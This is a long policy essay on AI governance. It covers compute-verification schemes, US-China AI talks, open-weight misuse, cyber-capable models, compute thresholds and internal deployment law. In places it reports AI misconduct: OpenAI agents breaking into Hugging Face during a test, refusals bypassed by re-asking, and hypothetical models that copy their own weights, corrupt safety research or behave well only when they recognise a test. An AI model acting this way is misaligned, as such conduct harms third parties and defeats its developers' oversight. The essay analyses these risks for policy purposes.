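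Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a developer had trained in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, including its data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would take snapshots from a random sample of chips, match them to the record, and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same result. If the developer had secretly trained a different model, some snapshots would not match an accurate record of the declared training run.

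The number of chips needed to cheat on an agreement is falling. At the speed assumed above, about 32,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 1047, in three months. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, a cheat could reach that capability with about 3,600 chips two years later. An agreement that lasted for years would therefore need steadily lower limits and more intrusive inspections. Reasoning training like R1's, which uses little compute, would be even harder to detect, so inspectors might have to test models as well as count chips.

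China's turn to domestic chips adds to the problem. Nvidia's sales leave records outside China, but only Chinese companies and officials know how many chips Chinese factories make. American export controls and Beijing's import restrictions both push China toward domestic chips. The export controls may therefore help the US keep its lead for now but make a later agreement harder to verify, unless inspectors can also visit the factories.

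### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held a first round of official AI talks in Geneva in 2024, but the talks did not lead to a regular exchange. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the governments agreed to start a formal AI dialogue. Beijing confirmed the agreement, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

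Trump and Xi took this further at the White House in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

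The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult, since an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

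The talks are good evidence that the two countries can discuss AI while they compete over it. The summit went ahead even though Washington had tightened its chip rules three days earlier and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Lintz's hope that Trump might be able to deal with China looks more reasonable than it did in January 2025. An incident channel could also prevent a disaster, for example by letting one government explain that an AI system attacked the other's networks without orders.

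But the US and China have so far not agreed to limit what either may build or to allow inspections. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two countries' willingness to exchange warnings is weak evidence that they would accept inspectors, who would see their most valuable commercial and military secrets. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

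Specialists who support the talks mostly advise against aiming for a treaty now. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves export controls off the agenda. They think the Geneva meeting stalled because the delegations were mismatched, and want both countries to send technical experts alongside senior officials. Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue they propose in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* on the regular meetings where the two militaries discuss safety at sea. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research centre, would begin with cyber and biological misuse by non-state actors, which both governments have an interest in preventing.

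These proposals could build the working relationships that later negotiators would need. They would do little about timing if AGI is close, because a series of small steps takes years. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 has reason to work on inspection methods now, so that the methods are ready if leaders suddenly want them after an accident.

### What other states can do

A deal between the US and China to slow AI development would work only until a third country caught up. If the next most capable developer were 18 months behind and kept its pace, the two could slow down for at most 18 months before it caught up. Open-weight models would shorten that period by giving everyone a better starting point. A long slowdown would therefore require more countries to join the deal, or control over the supply of chips.

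A few countries have unusual power over that supply. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, including the H200. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory the chips need. If these countries joined an agreement, they could refuse to supply a state that stayed out, and their companies' sales records would help inspectors estimate how many chips exist. They could also weaken American controls by declining to enforce them.

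Countries that host data centres have mattered more since the November rules, because their companies now have to show who rents their computing power. Chatham House had hoped that Britain and the EU would fill the gap left by the American retreat. They can develop testing methods and host talks, but a government with neither frontier developers nor control over a key part of the chip supply has few ways to make the US or China slow down.

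## Open models and the choice between restricting access and preparing society

Chip controls and international agreements may slow the next frontier model, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In January 2025, Lintz wrote that DeepSeek's R1 had made a near-frontier model available to everyone, including people who might use it for cyberattacks or bioweapons. Yet his list of new priorities contained nothing on defending society against such attacks. Other writers think this work should come first. They argue that if nobody can keep dangerous capabilities scarce, effort should go into patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and protecting infrastructure such as power grids.

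### Why scarcity is hard to maintain

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, block them and ban the customer. It loses those powers once it publishes the weights. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that controls modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer enough for chemical and biological weapons, because a group can now run a capable model unobserved on its own hardware. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) similarly argues against relying on export controls and ethical pledges, and calls for AI systems that detect and respond to attacks.

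Developers can still train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training cheaply, and sometimes they don't need to. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped testers develop attacks without any resistance.

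Falling costs make the problem worse each year. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains why in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A policy can target the frontier or a fixed capability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack a power grid. The frontier stays expensive, so a government can track it by watching a few huge data centres, but a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper until it can run on a gaming computer. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil, and inspections became more invasive and less effective.

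Export controls can therefore make sense for slowing a rival's frontier projects, even though they are useless against a terrorist with eight chips.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

Toner proposes treating the time before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer, in which society prepares for what attackers will soon be able to do. If someone can forecast a capability f months before it appears, and it takes another L months to become widely available, the buffer lasts f + L months. Better testing and forecasting increase f, while modest restrictions, such as keeping a new model private for a while, increase L. Toner supports both and objects only to restrictions meant to last indefinitely.

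In May 2024, before the alarm over DeepSeek, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, argued that controlling which models exist and who can use them would become less feasible as more developers could afford to build them.

They sort defences by where they interrupt an attack. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage after a success. Expected harm can be written as:

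expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

Each kind of measure reduces one of the three factors. In the case of an attack on a power grid, better detection and prosecution deter attempts, AI tools that patch flaws make attempts fail, and backup generators keep hospitals running if an attack succeeds. None of these measures requires knowing which model the attacker used. Halving all three factors would cut expected harm to an eighth of its original level.

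In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI policy should centre on resilience. They say a model often lacks the information to identify a harmful task. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user works in marketing or plans to steal passwords, so email filters and secure browsers will stop more fraud than the model's refusals. They also think restricting access concentrates risk, because if a few companies hold all the capable models, a single leak or a cheaper training method could expose a society that has neglected its other defences.

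The essay is best known for claiming that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Companies first have to turn models into products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

Slow diffusion gives little protection against misuse, however, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They base their case on misuse instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. They are fairly optimistic about software. Automated tools that anyone can download have found bugs at superhuman scale for years, but defenders have benefited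 more than attackers because they know their own systems better.

Slow diffusion may even count against resilience. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor list among the most exposed, are slow to adopt new tools, while an attacker can download a model and use it the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition won't be smooth by default and that the US government is bad at the patient, many-sided policymaking that resilience needs. They accept short restrictions that give defenders time, so in practice their position isn't far from Toner's.

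### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview tested the idea of a buffer in practice. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. With the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

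Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Fixing the flaws there went much more slowly:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
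| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic reported without fully checking them, because the maintainers asked it to. The number of patches was bound to rise, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

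At the confirmation rate in the table, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Even if Anthropic had reported all 530 in the seven weeks after launch, it would have needed about 44 more weeks, until about March 2027, to report the rest at that pace. If open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as AISI measured, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. At that spring's pace, some of the flaws the scan found would still be unfixed by then.

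Open models seem to have reached at least the middle of that range. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that in July Kimi K3 was still well below the most recent frontier models. GLM-5.3 came out in the summer, and the lag given in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with closed models from early 2026, probably a little short of Mythos Preview.

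Many defenders didn't get the full benefit of those months. Power, water and healthcare organisations were poorly represented at first, and more joined in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, and that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Attackers can also still use a flaw on any machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

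Access to the best model may not have been the main constraint on fixing software flaws. Businesses using Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. They could make the fixes themselves, without waiting for a volunteer. Paying more people to check and repair open-source software might have achieved more than withholding the best model for another month.

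### Staged access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took a different approach in September 2026, when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra widely but kept the model's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Ordinary users get the model's benefits sooner, but the buffer that gives society time to prepare then depends on safeguards holding against millions of users. Anthropic had written in May that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview.

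In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, AISI describes testing both models with those cyber safeguards switched off. The test used a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted route in. Starting without any login details, the models had to take control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, devising experiments and building their own tools, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

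The network was easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. Nobody was watching for intruders, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal services directly. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he still advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

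If the lag of four to seven months holds, open models will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills between January and April 2027. About three months of that lag had passed by the time AISI published its result, though OpenAI's own warning came in September. Much less is publicly known about what Astra's testers have fixed than about Glasswing's fixes. AISI cautions that past lags don't predict how soon open models will reproduce the capability jumps that began in April, so defenders may have longer, but they can't count on it.

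### Where restriction still matters

Software defenders have an unusual advantage because one patch can protect millions of machines at almost no cost per copy. Defending against a contagious pathogen is harder, because it spreads by itself, while developing a vaccine, producing it and persuading people to take it can take a year or more. A single successful biological attack could also kill so many people that stopping most attacks would not be enough.

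A short delay can help a lot in these conditions if defenders use it. Suppose, for illustration, that an open model would enable ten groups a year to attempt a biological attack, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and that no group could succeed without the model. Suppose too that better DNA screening and other defences take a year to install and then stop nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed. The table gives the chance of at least one successful attack in ten years.

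| | Model released now | Model released a year later |
|---|---|---|
| No new defences | 63% | 60% |
| New defences, ready after a year | 17% | 9% |

Critics of nonproliferation are right that delay alone achieves almost nothing, but it roughly halves the remaining risk when defences are ready by the time it ends. The delay is wasted if the government spends the year arguing about who should pay for screening. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

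Narayanan and Kapoor answer that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. An attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text, and screening can block those steps wherever the advice came from. This is a good argument for screening, but it is an argument against restricting access only if AI advice adds little to what people can already find.

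The best direct evidence on that point is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. The AI group scored higher on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

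Those two percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and both the models and people's skill at using them have improved since. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who might gain more from AI because they can already do the practical work. The result is a good reason to doubt that the models of 2025 turned novices into bioweapon makers, but a poor basis for assuming the same of models released in 2027.

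In OpenAI's 2025 tests, its open gpt-oss models answered written questions well but fell far short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after OpenAI had trained them to be as capable in biology as it could. OpenAI reasoned that releasing the models would add little risk because another open model was already about as capable. That may be right for each release on its own, but if every developer reasons this way, a long series of releases that each add little risk can make a dangerous capability public without anyone having decided that it should be.

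### Why loss of control is different

An adaptation buffer exists because the public gets a capability later than its developer does. If the danger comes from the developer's own system, there may be no buffer. A model that works against its developer is dangerous as soon as it has the necessary skills, perhaps during internal deployment, and defenders don't have a stronger model to use against it. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this risk. She writes that people have long experience with bad actors getting better tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

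Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, at least in part, because they think the defences that stop criminals would also stop a misaligned AI, since both would need to break into computers or obtain dangerous materials. A July 2026 incident gives this argument some support. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and stronger security at Hugging Face could have stopped them whatever the reason for the attack. But an outside organisation such as a hospital can't do much about a system that corrupts the safety research inside an AI company or copies its own weights to unmonitored servers.

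Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show its true probability to be zero. They expect organisations to give an AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that took orders too literally would fail early and be redesigned. This process works for clumsy systems, but much less well for one that behaves properly because it recognises a test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, which they regard as an engineering problem that AI tools can help detect.

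Adaptation can help more if people lose control gradually. Bernardi and colleagues consider a future in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions because AI seems to make them better or faster. Laws could keep people in charge of the most important decisions, auditors could check the rest, and regulators could remove a harmful AI from a powerful role, much as they break up monopolies. These measures take time and require institutions that still have the power to limit AI's role.

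Most resilience measures do no harm if loss of control turns out to be the bigger danger, but promoting open models could. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it because it spreads power and gives defenders better tools, but they accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change policy, though restricting access later would not work for any model whose weights were already public.

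## Laws triggered by training compute or by public release

Restrictions come too late once a model's weights are public, so a government that wants to prevent harm has to find out about a dangerous model before then. Most AI laws have relied on two triggers for this, imposing special duties when a company trains a model with more than a set amount of compute or when it puts the model on the market. Both triggers can now miss dangerous models, because reasoning models get strong results from less training compute, and companies use their newest models internally before releasing them.

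### What lawmakers wanted to catch

Compute thresholds apply only to the few models most likely to have dangerous new abilities. They also work early, because a developer has to reserve the compute well in advance, while nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The EU's AI Act relies on this, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, and gives developers two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office once they reach the threshold or learn that they have.

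The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Developers can contest this with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the current law on the Commission's *Article 51* page. In the US, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it.

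The market trigger comes from European product-safety law, which starts to apply when a manufacturer first supplies a product. This protects customers without restricting research. It makes sense for products such as toasters, which can't hurt the public while they are still in a laboratory. But an AI agent with internet access can cause harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

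### Strong results from little training

A common estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

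6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

V3's main training used a third of the compute in the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations in California's current law. Both laws count later training towards the total, but R1's reasoning training used about a twentieth as many chip hours as V3's main training, so R1 would still have been far below either threshold.

The same problem arises with newer models. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, GPT-5's training compute was above the EU's threshold but below California's. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but its training used about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

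These figures leave out the compute that people spend running a model. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach". Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference compute often improves results as much as 3 to 10 times as much training compute would. His rule of thumb is:

effective training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

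In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with about 10^27. The same rule gives the extra inference V3 would need to match a model trained at each threshold. The table also uses exponents of 0.5 and 1, the ends of the range in the research.

| Exponent | Extra inference to match 10^25 | Extra inference to match 10^26 |
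|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 times | 930 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 130 times |
| 1 | 3 times | 30 times |

The rule works best for problems that benefit from long, methodical thinking, especially those with checkable answers. Ord also notes that many methods stop improving after a certain amount of inference, though OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

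An attacker may care about only one task, and so could use far more inference compute on it than a company could provide for every customer. A company that used 100 times the inference on each task could serve only a hundredth as many tasks with the same chips. If a typical answer is 1,000 tokens long, 10,000 times as much is 10 million tokens, which takes less than a millionth of V3's training compute. How dangerous a model is therefore depends partly on how much compute someone uses to run it, which nobody knows when its training ends.

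*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists three other ways to get a powerful model without crossing a threshold, drawn from earlier work by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, or expand an already trained model. Counting later training toward the threshold closes some of these gaps. But in the EU, companies that fine-tune someone else's model take on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

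Ord also considers companies using the extra inference during training instead. A company could let a model think for a long time, train a new version to reach the same answers directly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and its final network played at about the level of a human professional without searching ahead. Nobody knows whether the method would work as well for general AI. If it did, the compute would count towards the EU's threshold. But Ord thinks the company could keep its progress hidden, because he reads the Act as requiring oversight only once a model is deployed in the EU.

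### Models that stay inside the company

In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, Lintz predicted that companies would keep their best models private, partly because they could profit from using a model directly, for example to trade stocks, and because generous investors left them with less need to sell access. The reader who doubted the trend thought that, if anything, companies had been keeping models private for shorter periods.

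Evidence since then supports part of each view. It was already normal for companies to use models internally before release. OpenAI's staff, for example, had GPT-4 six months before the public did. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) collects more recent examples from company documents. Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the later stages of training, and used Opus 4.7 substantially before releasing it. These examples don't show that delays before release are getting longer. The growth in Anthropic's revenue also suggests Lintz underestimated how much companies would gain from selling access.

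But he was right that unreleased models would matter more. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve has improved the company's data centres, its chip designs and the training of the models it runs on. When internal models speed up research in this way, the same delay before release matters more than it did with GPT-4.

Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking, a reason Lintz hadn't listed. The 2023 pledges on outside testing and safety reports would not have covered the model, because it wasn't a major public release.

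### Whether the EU's law covers internal use

Pistillo calls this an open question and argues that the Act covers most internal use. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use. The rules for general-purpose models apply only once a company has placed a model on the market, but Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, permissions and access to a company's code to do much research, so it will usually be part of a system.

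One of two important exemptions covers models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. It probably doesn't help the leading companies much, because the recital that sets it out, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The second exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company could claim that an AI built to do AI research qualifies, even though this is the internal use that most worries safety advocates. The claim would be weaker if the company planned to sell the model or also used it to write product code. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, reads the Act more narrowly than Pistillo does, as regulating only models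 placed on the EU market.

Pistillo's reading is plausible, but much of it rests on a recital. Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. The reading also depends on some connection to Europe. An American company that used a model only in California, and kept the model and its results away from European staff, would have a good argument that the Act didn't apply.

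Once the Act covers a model with systemic risk, its developer must test the model, reduce risks from its development as well as its use, and report serious incidents. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. It also requires signatories to describe how they have used the model to develop other models, and how they plan to improve it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The AI Office would learn a lot about internal use from this, though possibly only after the model had been used internally for months.

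### What California requires

California's law is much clearer about internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Senator Wiener wrote after the veto of SB 1047, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments.

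| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations, with exceptions in both directions | 10^26 operations |
| Later training | Counts towards the total | Counts towards the total |
| Minimum company size | None | $500 million in yearly revenue for most duties |
| Internal use | Disputed | Risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
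| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Outside checks | The code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions | No required audit, but companies must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Whistleblowers | A general EU directive protects people who report breaches | Special protection for staff who manage serious safety risks |

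New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident.

SB 53 also handles limited releases better than the 2023 pledges did. A company must publish a report on a new frontier model when it lets any outside party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving Mythos Preview to 50 organisations to find flaws in their own software would therefore probably have required a report, if the model was above the compute threshold.

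The rules on reporting incidents are narrow. A company must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so whether OpenAI had to report it would probably have depended on whether its agents had deceived the company. A law meant to give early warning should arguably cover such an attack even without deception.

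The special whistleblower protections apply to employees who assess, manage or address the risk of these incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and monthly updates on the company's response. An engineer in another department who notices something alarming has only California's general whistleblower protections, which mostly cover reports of lawbreaking.

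To pass SB 53, California dropped the earlier bill's yearly outside audits and its requirement for a way to shut a model down. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at the annual rate of $65 billion reported for August 2026. The law's main effect will therefore probably come from publicity and from what officials learn.

### Where compute thresholds still work

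A compute threshold is still a good way to find the companies most likely to develop a dangerous capability first, because those are usually the companies that spend the most on compute, but it doesn't reliably find every model that has the capability. Ansari similarly concludes that thresholds are a useful first screen but are not enough on their own.

Lowering the threshold over time won't solve this. To cover every model with a given capability, the threshold would have to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach that capability. If that compute fell threefold each year, the threshold would drop from 10^25 to 10^23 in a little over four years. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives 10^23 as the level at which the EU begins to treat a language model as general-purpose. Almost every serious developer would then have duties meant for only a few.

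The EU AI Act instead requires the Commission to update the compute threshold when necessary, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models. The threshold was under review in 2026. Raising it would limit how many models it covers, but the Commission would have to find dangerous models trained with less compute by other means. California's legislators acknowledged the same limit in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

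### Other ways to decide who is covered

Ord suggests keeping the main threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10^24 operations, for models trained further so that they benefit from large amounts of inference. R1 would have exceeded the lower threshold. But Ord admits that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut, and that the lower threshold would soon catch too many models for the same reason as the higher one.

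Another option is to regulate companies by size instead of regulating individual models. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue test, which spares small firms. But a company that keeps its best model private may earn little from it. If its revenue stays below $500 million, it doesn't have to write a framework or send the state any internal-use summaries, however powerful the model is.

Spending on AI research and compute would be a better test. It would cover a well-funded company with no customers, and it would include the cost of experiments and inference. If DeepSeek really had about 50,000 Hopper chips in early 2025, using them for a year at $2 per chip per hour would have cost almost $900 million, over 150 times the price of V3's final training run. A spending test would still miss a small firm that cheaply improves an open model, and companies could try to move costs into subsidiaries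 or partnerships.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, and the EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to rely on them. But they are expensive, and they come too late to influence how a company trains or secures a model. Inference scaling also complicates them, because a model that fails a dangerous task on a small compute budget may succeed on one a thousand times larger. Testers therefore need to report how much compute they used and whether the results were still improving when they stopped. Tests work best as a second step, after regulators have used compute or spending to identify which companies to look at.

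Governments could also monitor how people use models. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who run very large jobs, as banks do with their customers, and keep records. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 use technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a determined state that ran the models itself. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's built-in safeguards. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment, though a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Monitoring individual requests would intrude much more on privacy than counting training runs, and it would miss anyone running an open model on their own machines.

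Regular reporting is the most promising way to cover internal deployment because it doesn't depend on when a company releases a model. Ord's main recommendation is similar to this, that companies disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for greater ones. Reporting every three months may be too infrequent. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about two-thirds between reports. A better rule would also require a report whenever a company gives an internal model important new permissions or finds that the model is speeding up research much more than the previous one did.

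Officials would still depend on what the company chose to measure and how honestly it described the results. SB 53 makes it illegal to mislead the public or the state about catastrophic risk, but an official reading a summary can't easily tell whether the company's tests were any good. External evaluators working inside the company could check the tests if the company let them see enough.

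## Relying on AI companies: commitments, insiders and calls to stop

An evaluator who sees only what a company chooses to show depends on that company's goodwill, as does anyone who relies on its published promises. In 2023, many safety advocates hoped the leading companies would follow their own safety frameworks until governments passed laws. The most demanding promise was to stop development if a model became too dangerous for the available precautions.

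### How competition weakens a promise to pause

Suppose two equally strong companies must each decide whether to pause. A company that pauses alone loses customers, staff and investors to the other. The first column of figures in the table gives made-up commercial payoffs for one company. The other two columns show those payoffs minus the expected loss from a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent if both companies pause, 20 percent if only one continues and 25 percent if both continue.

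| What the companies do | Commercial payoff | If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10 | If it counts as a loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the rival pauses | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Only this company pauses | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Both continue | 1 | −1.5 | −6.5 |

A company that considers only commercial payoffs does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. If both companies reason this way, both continue and each gets a payoff of 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. A promise to pause doesn't change this outcome unless breaking it carries a large enough penalty.

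If the loss is 10, each company does best by doing the same as its rival. It is then worth promising to pause if the rival does, as long as each can check what the other is doing. If the loss is 30, each company does better by pausing even if its rival continues.

But the table assumes that one company's pause always makes a catastrophe less likely. A company that considers its rival careless may believe that pausing would make a catastrophe more likely, because the rival would then reach the dangerous stage first. In that case, a greater fear of catastrophe would give the company more reason to continue.

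### What the companies promised and what they did

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safety measures, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A few months later, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were so close on Epoch AI's index that their margins of error overlapped. A company without a clear lead would rarely have to pause under the new policy.

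The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had already said that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Outsiders would at least learn from the announcement that standards were falling. But if several companies each aim to be a little safer than the least careful one, that company's standards will determine how careful the others are.

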